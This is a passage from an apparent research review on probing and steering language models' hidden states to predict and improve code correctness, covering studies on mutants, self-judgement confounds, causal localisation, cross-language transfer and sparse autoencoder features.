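Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that distinguishing a solution from a damaged copy is a different task from judging an independent program. A failed attempt may use another algorithm, so no single token marks where it departs from the reference solution. Adding rewrites that changed names and structure but kept the underlying approach had almost no effect, which fits this conclusion.

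The conclusion doesn't explain why accuracy on BigCodeBench fell below chance. One possible reason is that the direction tracks how predictable a program is. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) found in ten Java projects that buggy code is less predictable to a statistical language model, and that fixing the bugs makes it more predictable. A mutation often puts an unexpected token into otherwise ordinary code, so a direction learned from pairs of original and mutated programs could give predictable programs high scores.

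On BigCodeBench, this tendency would usually lead to the wrong choice, because the reference solution was the most predictable of the four programs for only 5% to 6% of the problems in the 2025 study. It would do much less harm on HumanEval, where the reference was the most predictable for 21% to 37% of the problems. The results for individual models on HumanEval are consistent with this. The reference was most often the most predictable program for Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder, and the mutants' directions scored 60.7% and 52.5% for these two models, compared with 39.3% for Mistral and 37.8% for CodeLlama. But this comparison covers only four models, and Qwen2.5-Coder also did best with other directions.

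The direction from failed attempts may also have scored 56.7% partly because it detects reference solutions, in which case the gap overstates how much isolating the fault lowered the score. The ranking of the sources on BigCodeBench supports this. The two sources that contrast reference solutions with models' programs scored 56.7% and 35.2%, while the synthetic pairs and the mutants, which don't, scored about 20%.

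The rewrites are evidence against this explanation. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rewrote only the incorrect programs, so adding them made model-written code a sign of incorrectness. If recognising the author were enough, accuracy on BigCodeBench should have risen, but it stayed at 19%. This test is weak because a rewritten mutant still follows the reference solution's approach. A better test would use the mutants' direction to rank a single model's own programs, so that every candidate has the same author.

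### Attempts by the same model

*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that the same model wrote for the same problem. It studied six diffusion language models for code, which start with a sequence of masked tokens and fill in many positions over repeated steps instead of writing from left to right.

The researchers averaged the hidden states over each program's tokens and took the difference between the means for passing and failing attempts as the probe's direction. They used only problems that had both, and measured AUROC within each problem. AUROC at each model's best layer ranged from 0.67 for Stable-DiffCoder to 0.81 for LLaDA-flash, a much larger model. Problem difficulty and author identity can't explain these results, but failing attempts may be longer or messier than passing ones.

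To control for that, Miglani and colleagues also used mutants, with edits such as replacing `<` with `<=`. Their design differs from that of Ribeiro and colleagues in an important way. Both groups of programs contain edits of the same kind, and the groups differ in whether the edited program still passes. A probe therefore can't succeed just by noticing that someone has altered the code. The results were:

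| Model | Programs | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | 392 mutants from 52 MBPP+ problems | 0.670 |
| DiffuCoder | 334 mutants from 44 HumanEval problems | 0.692 |
| DiffuCoder | Mutants of its own programs | 0.774 |
| Stable-DiffCoder | 399 mutants of reference solutions | 0.730 |
| LLaDA-flash | 399 mutants of reference solutions | 0.800 |

This is the best evidence so far that hidden states reflect the effect of a small fault. On HumanEval, DiffuCoder's 0.692 is close to the 71.6% that Ribeiro and colleagues got by comparing mutants with unedited solutions, so detecting the edit may have contributed little to their result. But the models differ, and Miglani and colleagues picked the best layer using the same scores they report, which makes their figures somewhat too high.

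The study appears to compute a new direction for each set of programs, so it also doesn't show whether a direction computed from mutants can rank a model's real attempts.

The hidden states also added little to what the models' outputs already showed. On 19 problems, the probe on DiffuCoder had an AUROC of 0.842, and a confidence score based on the model's token probabilities had 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model, the probe scored 0.677 on 56 problems and the average token probability scored 0.703. The probes might therefore be measuring the models' confidence, which is often lower for faulty programs but can be high when the model has missed the fault.

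### Correctness or the model's own judgement

A probe trained on correctness labels can also learn the model's opinion of an answer, because that opinion usually matches the label. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates the two by looking at cases where they disagree. The study used mathematics problems and questions about films, not code.

Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question eight times. Lu kept one correct and one incorrect answer per question and asked the model whether it believed each one. Only confident judgements counted, meaning those where the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. Lu took the hidden states from the last token of the answer, before asking the model about its belief.

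A small example shows how a probe can go wrong. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second is 2 if the model accepts the answer and −2 if it rejects it. Suppose also that the model accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. The average state is then (1, 1.2) for correct answers and (−1, −0.4) for wrong ones, so the mean difference is (2, 1.6). Leaving out the division by its length, the scores are:

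| Answer | Model's judgement | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | (1, 2) | 5.2 |
| Correct | Rejects | (1, −2) | −1.2 |
| Wrong | Accepts | (−1, 2) | 1.2 |
| Wrong | Rejects | (−1, −2) | −5.2 |

The AUROC for correctness is 0.92, yet the probe scores every wrong answer the model accepts above every correct answer the model rejects. The probe fails on exactly the wrong answers the model accepts, although its training never used the model's judgements.

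Lu found this pattern in real models. Lu computed a mean-difference direction from correctness labels in one subject and tested it on the other subject. In all eight tests (four models, with transfer in both directions), the direction tended to rank accepted wrong answers above rejected correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.567 to 0.874 for this wrong order.

Lu then tried to separate the two properties. Let A be the average state of correct answers that the model accepts, B of correct answers that it rejects, C of wrong answers that it accepts, and D of wrong answers that it rejects. The two directions are

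judgement = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

correctness = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

The judgement and correctness directions each compare answers that differ in one of these properties, giving both values of the other equal weight. Where the model's judgement disagreed with the answer's correctness, the judgement direction predicted the judgement with an AUROC of 0.572 to 0.928 across subjects. The correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.167 to 0.441, below chance in every test. The gap between the directions remained after Lu removed the effects of answer length and token probability from the scores. The same adjustment would show whether the directions for the BigCodeBench mutants depend on predictability.

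Cases of disagreement are a harsh test because the model's judgement is wrong in all of them. A probe that uses the same misleading evidence as the judgement will also be wrong, even if it doesn't measure the judgement itself. Lu therefore also analysed all the answers together, comparing answers to the same question. In all eight tests, scores along the correctness direction still depended more on the model's judgement than on correctness. Under either explanation, the probe would tend to miss the same faults as the model.

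The same test is possible with code. Campos and colleagues treat a program's correctness and the correctness of the model's verdict as separate targets, partly because a probe for one can track the other. Their published rates imply that Qwen3-Coder-30B rejected about 180 of its own passing programs and accepted about 230 failing ones in one set of LiveCodeBench programs. In its corresponding set, gpt-oss-20b rejected about 640 passing programs, half of the total, and accepted about 75 failing ones. If a probe detects faults independently of the verdict, it should give the rejected passing programs higher correctness scores than the accepted failing ones for the same problem.

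## Whether probes carry over to new benchmarks and languages

A probe is most useful for programs that nobody has tested yet. These often involve a different kind of task or programming language than the probe's training data. Campos and colleagues measured how well predictors of correctness perform under such shifts. They trained predictors on LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, and vice versa. They also trained on one of Python, C++ and Java and tested on another, using different problems for training and testing.

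The judging prompt required Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b to say in a single token, "Yes" or "No", whether a program they had written was correct. gpt-oss normally reasons before it answers, but the researchers made it answer immediately because reasoning would have taken about 1,100 tokens per program.

### The program and the verdict

Campos and colleagues used this one reading of the program to predict both program correctness (whether the program passes its tests) and verdict correctness (whether the model's "Yes" or "No" agrees with the tests). If a model rejects a failing program, the program is incorrect but the verdict is correct. Predicting program correctness helps someone decide which programs to test, while predicting verdict correctness helps them decide when to rely on the model's answer.

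The verdicts were often wrong. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of passing programs a model accepts and the share of failing programs it rejects, was between 57% and 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The last two columns of the table show how often each answer was right, calculated from the pass and acceptance rates for the first split of the data.

| Model | Programs | Balanced accuracy | "Yes" was right | "No" was right |
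|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | LiveCodeBench | 74.4% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | BigCodeBench | 58.3% | 46% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Recent problems, Python | 73.8% | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Recent problems, C++ | 63.8% | 40% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Recent problems, Java | 64.4% | 59% | 72% |
| gpt-oss-20b | LiveCodeBench | 62.8% | 89% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-20b | BigCodeBench | 61.7% | 59% | 64% |
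| gpt-oss-20b | Recent problems, Python | 62.2% | 88% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Recent problems, C++ | 57.2% | 77% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Recent problems, Java | 65.4% | 79% | 52% |

The two models made different mistakes when judging their own programs. On LiveCodeBench, 80.4% of gpt-oss's programs passed but it accepted only 44.6%, so most of the programs it rejected had passed. On BigCodeBench, only 40.2% of Qwen3-Coder's programs passed but it accepted 71.7%, and most of the programs it accepted had failed.

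### Six predictors

The study compared six predictors:

- **Output confidence** is the probability of "Yes" when the target is program correctness, and the probability of whichever answer the model gave when the target is verdict correctness. It needs no training.
- **The probe** is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the judging prompt.
- **The correctness direction** comes from pairs of passing and failing programs, as in the 2025 study by Ribeiro and colleagues. The researchers used it only for program correctness.
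- **EigenScore** measures how far apart the hidden states of several programs for the same problem lie. A model that can solve a problem should write similar programs, so a wide spread counts as a sign of failure. EigenScore rates problems, not individual programs.
- **Counterfactual simulation** and the **value probe** read only the small part of the hidden state that controls the verdict.

For each predictor that reads a chosen layer, the researchers picked that layer using only data from the training benchmark or language, and did not change it for the new one.

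### Causal localisation

Counterfactual simulation and the value probe come from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They reasoned that a probe can pick up features that accompany correct answers in the training data without helping to produce them, and that such features may stop being informative when the data changes. In one task, a model judged whether an item's price fell within a given range, and a probe predicted the model's successes with an AUROC of 0.955. When they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation's fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of their ten tests under shift, all in natural language.

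Causal localisation is the search for the part of the hidden state that controls the answer. Campos and colleagues explain it by analogy with debugging. A programmer runs a program on two inputs and pauses both runs at the same line. They then copy one variable's value from the second run into the first and let the first run continue. If the first run now gives the output expected from the second, that variable controls the output.

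A language model has no named variables, and the information behind a verdict may be spread over many of the numbers in a hidden state. The method therefore learns a subspace, a small set of directions, and swaps only the part of the hidden state that lies along them. Let h(b) be the hidden state for one program, the base, and h(s) the hidden state for another, the source. The new state is

h_new = h(b) + R Rᵀ (h(s) − h(b))

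The columns of R are the learned directions, which are at right angles to each other and have length 1. Multiplying by R Rᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions. Suppose a hidden state had two numbers and R contained only the direction of the first. With a base of (3, 5) and a source of (−2, 7), the new state would be (−2, 5). The model then finishes its calculation for the base from the new state.

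Training adjusts R until the base gets the source's verdict. If the source's verdict is "No" and the base's is "Yes", the swap should change the base's answer to "No". If the verdicts match, the answer should not change. Interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, is the share of swaps on new pairs that give the intended answer. Campos and colleagues used six directions per layer and only programs that the model had judged correctly.

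Counterfactual simulation scores a program by using it as the source for 16 fixed bases. To predict program correctness, it averages the probability of "Yes" over the 16 altered runs. To predict verdict correctness, it averages the probability of the verdict the program received. A state that clearly encodes a verdict should produce that verdict on most of the bases, while an uncertain one should not. The drawback is that each program requires 16 extra runs of the model.

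The value probe is a logistic regression on the six numbers Rᵀh, which give the position of the program's hidden state along the six directions. It requires no swaps once the subspace is known. For program correctness, it is trained on the test results, and its score is the predicted probability of a pass. For verdict correctness, it is trained to distinguish "Yes" from "No" on correctly judged programs, and its score is |p − 0.5|, where p is the predicted probability of "Yes". Both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1 score 0.4 because they indicate a clear verdict, while p = 0.55 scores 0.05.

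### Predicting whether the verdict is right

The table gives the AUROC for verdict correctness, averaged over three divisions of the problems. "LCB" is LiveCodeBench and "BCB" is BigCodeBench, and an arrow points from the training data to the test data.

| Model | Predictor | LCB | LCB → BCB | BCB | BCB → LCB | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Confidence | 0.672 | 0.552 | 0.555 | 0.669 | 0.644 | 0.643 |
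| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 | 0.516 | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Counterfactual simulation | 0.692 | 0.453 | 0.560 | 0.680 | 0.759 | 0.728 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Value probe | 0.740 | 0.485 | 0.579 | 0.695 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Confidence | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.597 | 0.544 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 | 0.476 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
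| gpt-oss-20b | Counterfactual simulation | 0.779 | 0.572 | 0.601 | 0.556 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Value probe | 0.695 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

Causal localisation helped Qwen3-Coder when the language changed. The ordinary probe's score fell by 0.093, while the value probe's fell by 0.031. Averaged over the six language pairs, the value probe beat the best non-causal method by 0.042, with a margin of error of 0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method did significantly better.

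Even for Qwen3-Coder, the advantage came mostly from recognising problems where the verdicts were unreliable. Within problems, all its trained predictors had nearly the same AUROC in a new language, between 0.616 and 0.618.

No predictor of whether a verdict was correct carried over reliably between benchmarks. Qwen3-Coder's three trained predictors all scored below chance when fitted on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench.

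One simple explanation for much of this is that on LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss's "Yes" was usually right and its "No" usually wrong, so a predictor can do well just by detecting which answer the model gave. "Yes" made up 73% of the right verdicts and 10% of the wrong ones. Scoring "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0 would give an AUROC of (1 + 0.73 − 0.10) / 2 ≈ 0.81, close to the probe's 0.829. Confidence doesn't capture this pattern, because it is high for any confident answer, whether "Yes" or "No".

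The same rule fails on BigCodeBench, where gpt-oss's "No" was slightly more reliable than its "Yes". The rule would score 0.47 there, and the probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.478. The rule carries over between languages because gpt-oss's "Yes" was the more reliable answer in all three. It would average 0.70 across them, about as high as any of the trained predictors in a new language.

For Qwen3-Coder, "No" was the more reliable answer in all three languages, but a score based only on which answer the model gave would average 0.62. The value probe scored 0.728, so it must use other information. A stronger baseline for both models would combine each model's answer with its confidence.

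### Why a reliable swap can still predict badly

The gain comes from the six learned directions rather than the small size of the subspace. At the layers the researchers had chosen for Qwen3-Coder, value probes on the learned subspace scored 0.70 to 0.75 in a new language, while probes on random subspaces of the same size scored 0.48 to 0.61. The swaps did not improve the predictions, since counterfactual simulation did no better than the value probe.

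A high swap accuracy shows that a subspace controls the verdict, but the verdict may be wrong. For example, if a subspace encoded only the word the model is about to produce, swapping it would change the answer every time, but the subspace would hold no information about whether that answer was right.

In gpt-oss, the value probe generally did worse at the layers where more swaps worked. At layers 17 to 21, 91% to 95% of swaps worked, and the probe's AUROC for verdict correctness in a new language was 0.52 to 0.58, no better than random subspaces. At layers 11 and 13, 54% to 64% of swaps worked, and the probe reached 0.56 to 0.68. By the later layers, the model may already have computed its answer, so right and wrong verdicts look equally definite. In Qwen3-Coder, however, layers with 95% swap accuracy were still informative, so swap accuracy alone can't identify a useful layer.

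Huang and colleagues had found a closer link in natural language, where subspaces with higher swap accuracy generally predicted correctness better, though the benefit levelled off as swap accuracy approached 100%. They also found some early-layer subspaces that controlled the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes what they encode equally well whether or not its final answer is right.

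### Predicting whether the program passes

The results for program correctness, in the same format, were:

| Model | Predictor | LCB | LCB → BCB | BCB | BCB → LCB | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Confidence | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.815 | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.697 | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Correctness direction | 0.844 | 0.580 | 0.590 | 0.731 | 0.807 | 0.799 |
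| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Counterfactual simulation | 0.839 | 0.644 | 0.635 | 0.813 | 0.848 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Value probe | 0.838 | 0.642 | 0.664 | 0.815 | 0.861 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Confidence | 0.723 | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.721 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.649 | 0.690 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Correctness direction | 0.767 | 0.618 | 0.608 | 0.676 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
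| gpt-oss-20b | Counterfactual simulation | 0.780 | 0.647 | 0.652 | 0.724 | 0.820 | 0.710 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Value probe | 0.803 | 0.638 | 0.652 | 0.712 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

Within one language, the probe was the best predictor for both models. In a new language, its score fell from 0.878 to 0.790 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.859 to 0.693 for gpt-oss, while the score for confidence hardly changed. For Qwen3-Coder, three trained methods still significantly outperformed confidence, by 0.044 to 0.054. For gpt-oss, training gave no significant advantage in a new language. The causal methods did not beat the best of the other methods for either model.

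Letting gpt-oss reason before answering modestly improved its results over answering immediately. On a sample of 498 programs, its balanced accuracy rose from 62.4% to 67.8%, and the AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.68 to 0.73. With reasoning, it scored well below the trained predictors when they were tested on the language they were trained on, but slightly above all of them when they were tested on a new language.

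Predictions of program correctness stayed well above chance when the benchmark changed. But no trained predictor then beat confidence by more than 0.006, and repeated runs of the same method can differ by 0.02. For both models, counterfactual simulation and the value probe scored almost the same as confidence. This makes sense if their subspace mainly holds the model's own verdict, since confidence measures that verdict directly.

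Lu's experiments outside code support the same conclusion. Lu took the judgement and correctness directions from mathematics and film questions and applied them, without further training, to two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA. On answers the model misjudged, the judgement direction predicted the model's judgement better than chance in all 16 tests, while the correctness direction predicted correctness worse than chance in all 16. A direction that carries over to new data may therefore be tracking the model's judgement rather than correctness.

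### Finding hard problems and choosing programs

The AUROCs in the two tables pool programs from different problems. When programs were compared only with others for the same problem, the AUROC for program correctness in a new language was 0.58 to 0.64 across all methods and both models, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 when pooled. For Qwen3-Coder, confidence was the best method within problems, at 0.629.

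A probe trained on hidden states from before any code is written shows how well correctness can be predicted from recognizing the problem alone. Campos and colleagues recorded hidden states at three points: the end of the judging prompt, the end of the code as the model wrote it, and the end of the original prompt, before any code existed. They compared the three probes on the same candidates, so the numbers differ slightly from those in the table above.

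| Model | Hidden state taken from | Same language: pooled | Within problems | New language: pooled | Within problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Judging prompt | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.779 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | End of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.795 | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Problem only | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.755 | 0.531 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Judging prompt | 0.851 | 0.772 | 0.704 | 0.609 |
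| gpt-oss-20b | End of the code | 0.864 | 0.781 | 0.673 | 0.623 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Problem only | 0.720 | 0.524 | 0.669 | 0.478 |

Judged by pooled scores for Qwen3-Coder, the problem-only probe (0.891) would seem as good at assessing programs as the probe given the programs (0.886), even though it was given none.

The problem-only probe also gives a rough idea of the noise. Its within-problem AUROC should be exactly 0.5, but the reported values range from 0.478 to 0.531, perhaps because of small numerical differences between runs. Qwen3-Coder's judging-prompt probe scores 0.553 and 0.540, barely outside that range. Probing at the end of the code is clearly more informative and requires no separate judging step.

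gpt-oss is the exception. When the training and test programs were in the same language or from the same benchmark, its trained predictors reached 0.69 to 0.78 within problems. Seeing the code also raised its pooled score considerably. Its hidden states therefore do help to separate passing programs from failing ones for the same problem, but most of this ability disappeared in a new language.

Given these results, the predictors are better for choosing which problems to check than for choosing among several programs for one problem. Running more tests is likely to be a better use of time for the second task.

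For choosing problems, comparing several samples was no more reliable than judging them one at a time. A problem counted as solved if at least half of its programs passed. On LiveCodeBench, EigenScore, which compares the samples, performed at chance level for Qwen3-Coder (AUROC 0.504), while confidence averaged over the same programs reached 0.877. On BigCodeBench the two were close, at 0.658 and about 0.67. A wide spread among samples may not indicate failure in code because, as Vu and colleagues point out, a task can have several correct solutions that use different algorithms.

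### Other tests across languages and models

AutoProbe's cross-language results look better than those of Campos and colleagues, but they measure something different. Vu and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B write ten programs per problem for a version of HumanEval in eight languages. They trained AutoProbe on seven languages and tested it on the eighth. Its F1 score averaged 0.80, ranging from 0.67 for shell scripts to 0.89 for JavaScript, compared with averages of 0.76 for OPENIA and 0.68 for a classifier based on CodeT5+.

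This study uses accuracy and F1, which can't distinguish a classifier that recognises hard problems from one that recognises faulty programs. Both measures count right and wrong labels over all programs together, so a classifier that gave all ten programs for a problem the same label could score well, as long as most of them had that label.

The design may make it easier for a classifier to carry over to a new language, because HumanEval has the same problems in every language and Vu and colleagues describe no split by problem. Without such a split, a classifier tested on a Python program would have been trained on about 70 labelled programs for the same problem in other languages, and could learn from them which problems DeepSeek-Coder tends to solve.

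The tests across models have a similar weakness. When AutoProbe was trained only on other models, F1 fell most for CodeLlama, but it also fell from 0.78 to 0.68 for Magicoder and from 0.73 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-Coder. The models' hidden states may encode correctness differently, or the cut-off between "pass" and "fail" may not suit a new model. CodeLlama passed 39% of the time on HumanEval and 42% on MBPP, while the other two passed 63% to 79% of the time, so a cut-off learned from them could label too many of CodeLlama's programs correct. Within-problem AUROC would show whether the probe had also failed to rank the programs correctly.

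Predictions for single lines seem to carry over less well. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B, a small model, contributed to each line of code it wrote. They summarised each trace as a set of numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected, and trained a classifier to find faulty lines. The AUROCs were:

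| Tested on | Trained on the same language | Trained on another language | Highest-token-probability baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.799 | 0.532 to 0.554 | 0.513 |
| Java | 0.681 | 0.587 to 0.622 | 0.563 |
| C++ | 0.722 | 0.571 to 0.593 | 0.541 |

He and colleagues describe this as robust generalisation because the transferred classifiers always beat the baseline. But for Python, the classifiers lost more than four-fifths of their advantage over chance when transferred. The label for each line also came from GPT-4o instead of tests, so the classifier may partly have learned to predict what GPT-4o labels as an error.

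Huang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States*, ranked the lines of programs already known to be wrong. Such a ranking compares each line only with others in the same program, so recognising that a problem is hard does not improve it. The labelled training data covered 368 Python tasks. The tests covered editing Python code, translating between Python and Java, and repairing Java code, with three models for each.

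For all three models, the line that an ordinary probe ranked highest in editing and repair contained a smaller share of the faulty tokens than the line with the lowest average token confidence. The probe did better only in translation. Huang, Ma and colleagues improved on it by first training a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state with a few active features, on a much larger amount of code. The line ranked highest using these features contained a larger share of the faulty tokens than the probe's line in all nine tests, and a larger share than the least confident line in eight. The exception was Qwen2.5-Coder on Java repair, where the autoencoder's top-ranked lines contained 19% of the faulty tokens and the least confident lines contained 25%.

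## Changing hidden states to test for cause

A probe can predict test results from information that the model never uses. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 if the program will pass and −1 if it will fail, but the later layers use only the second to compute the next token. A probe on the first number would have an AUROC of 1, yet changing that number would not change any token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, gives this as one reason why an accurate probe does not explain behaviour.

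Researchers test whether a model uses some information by changing its hidden state and observing what it does next. Campos and colleagues did this with subspace swaps, but they tested what controls a model's verdict, not what makes its code work.

### Decodable and used information

Information is decodable if a probe can read it, and used if changing it changes the output. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes an early test of the difference by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed a property from a model's hidden states and measured the effect on its behaviour. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not indicate how much removing that property affected the model's behaviour.

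Probe accuracy can be high where the causal effect is low, or the reverse. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the hidden states for the objects changed the answer, although a probe could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from these states, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

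Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, found a similar mismatch in code. They studied Llama-3.1-8B's attention heads, which move information between tokens, for five types of security flaw. For each type, they trained a probe on every head to distinguish safe programs from vulnerable ones. They then switched off the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, one at a time, and measured how much the model's preference for the safe program changed.

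The rank correlation between probe accuracy and this effect was close to zero for all five types, though testing only the top 256 of 1,024 heads may have lowered it. The head with the largest effect never ranked higher than about 64th by probe accuracy, so picking the ten most accurate heads would have missed it every time.

### How steering works

Activation steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states while the model writes:

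h_new = h + α × s × v

Here v is the correctness direction, scaled to length 1, and s is the typical length of a hidden state. Some studies leave out s. The strength α sets the size of the push, and a positive α pushes towards passing programs while a negative one pushes towards failing programs. The model continues from the new hidden states, and the researchers run the tests on the program it writes.

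Most studies report pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt. This number mixes repairs with damage. If the model solves a share p of the problems without steering, and steering repairs a share r of the failing programs and breaks a share b of the passing ones, then

new pass@1 = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × r

Some repairs happen by chance, because any disturbance of the hidden states gives the model something like a second attempt, which will sometimes succeed where the first failed. A fair test therefore compares changes along the correctness direction with changes of the same size in random directions.

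### Adding a correctness direction

The broadest claim for steering comes from *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. Its authors computed a correctness direction for two open models and tested it on MBPP+:

| Model | Largest gain in pass@1 from adding | Largest loss from subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 15.6% | 12.9% |
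| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.0% | 11.7% |

The paper concludes that a single direction controls whether the code is correct. It also finds that a direction that separates passing from failing programs well is not always good for steering.

It is unclear from the abstract whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points. For a model that solves 60% of the problems, a gain of 15.6 points would mean 75.6%, while a relative gain of 15.6% would mean 69.4%. The abstract also omits how the authors chose the strength, what effect random directions had, and how many passing programs broke when the direction was added. The figures are the largest changes observed, so they will be too high if the authors chose the best setting on the same problems.

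Miglani and colleagues did compare their direction with random ones, and found no gain. They steered DiffuCoder, one of their diffusion models, with their probe's direction:

| Direction added | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.433 |
| Random (average of ten) | 0.429 |
| Towards passing | 0.388 |
| Towards failing | 0.298 |

In a second experiment with 30 tasks, DiffuCoder solved 15 without steering, 14 when pushed towards passing and 5 when pushed towards failing. With random directions, it solved 14 to 16. When only the positions the model had not yet filled in were steered, it solved 15 when pushed towards passing and 10 when pushed towards failing. Adding a new direction, trained to make reference solutions more probable, cut the number of solved tasks to 5.

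Adding random noise to DiffuCoder's hidden states lowered the probe's AUROC but hardly affected pass@1. The model may make little use of the information the probe reads, or later layers may have compensated for the noise. Diffusion models generate code differently from the Qwen models in the ICML paper, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

In *CASS-RTL*, Akyash, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) report clear gains for hardware designs in Verilog. They looked for attention heads whose behaviour differs more between a correct and an incorrect design than between two correct ones. At each generation step, they moved the output of these heads part of the way towards its average for correct designs. The size of the shift therefore depends on how far the output is from that average, whereas ordinary steering always adds the same vector.

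On the benchmark VerilogEval, this raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B from 37.1% to 48.7%. Steering with simple mean differences, on heads chosen by their probes, reached 44.8%. With ten attempts per problem, the gain shrank from 11.6 points to 5.8, so part of the benefit probably came from more reliably producing solutions the model could already find. Switching off the selected heads reduced performance far more than switching off random ones. But Akyash and colleagues did not steer with random directions or count how many previously passing designs failed after steering.

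Yan and Yao combined two directions, one for security and one for correctness, and applied each to the heads that had the most effect on that property. The largest improvement was on 51 questions about unsafe deserialisation, a flaw in how programs load stored data. Llama answered 30 of them correctly without steering, 28 with the security direction alone, and 48 with both directions.

GPT-4.1 judged these answers, and Yan and Yao chose the settings using the same questions. Where unit tests were available, their results showed the same rise or fall in correctness as GPT-4.1's judgments. For another flaw, cross-site scripting, using the two directions together lowered the unit-test pass rate by 7.9 points.

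### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders to find out what their correctness direction represents. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Because only a few features are active at once, a person can often recognise what a feature responds to, such as Python syntax.

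In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) applied this method to Gemma-2-2B, which solved 29.9% of the MBPP problems. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. They then searched all 26 layers for features that differed between problems the model went on to solve and problems it failed. They used half of the problems to choose features, 10% to set thresholds and strengths, and 40% for testing.

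The feature that best predicted failure had an F1 score of 0.821. It was associated with words such as "None", but also with unrelated foreign words. The feature that best predicted success responded mostly to formatting and had an F1 score of only 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents errors as anomalies but has no matching representation of correctness.

The pass rate explains this difference better. If 70.1% of programs fail, calling every program incorrect gives an F1 score of 0.824, while calling every program correct gives 0.460. Both features had an AUROC of about 0.6. At that failure rate, the published precision and recall imply that the failure feature flagged about 98% of programs, so it would be of little use for warning of incorrect ones.

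For steering, Tahimic and Cheng used a different feature, which was active on a share of solved problems 22 percentage points higher than its share of failed ones. Steering succeeded, for example, on a task to count how often each character occurs in a text. The original program returned zero for every character, and the one generated with steering counted them correctly.

Overall, steering repaired 4.04% of the failing programs and broke 14.66% of the passing ones. By the formula above, pass@1 would fall from 29.9% to about 28.3%. Tahimic and Cheng chose the strength that repaired the most programs, without counting those it broke, so weaker steering might have done less harm. They propose steering only when the failure feature predicts an error, but a feature that flags 98% of programs would leave the result almost unchanged.

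They also altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write the steering feature into its hidden states. This broke 83.6% of the passing programs, while doing the same for a control feature unrelated to correctness broke 19.0%. Without the steering feature, the model often wrote only comments or nothing, which suggests that it needs the feature to produce any code, whether right or wrong.

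Removing the control feature also repaired 5.5% of the failing programs, more than steering did. This result shows how many repairs a disturbance can produce by chance, although removing a feature differs from adding one.

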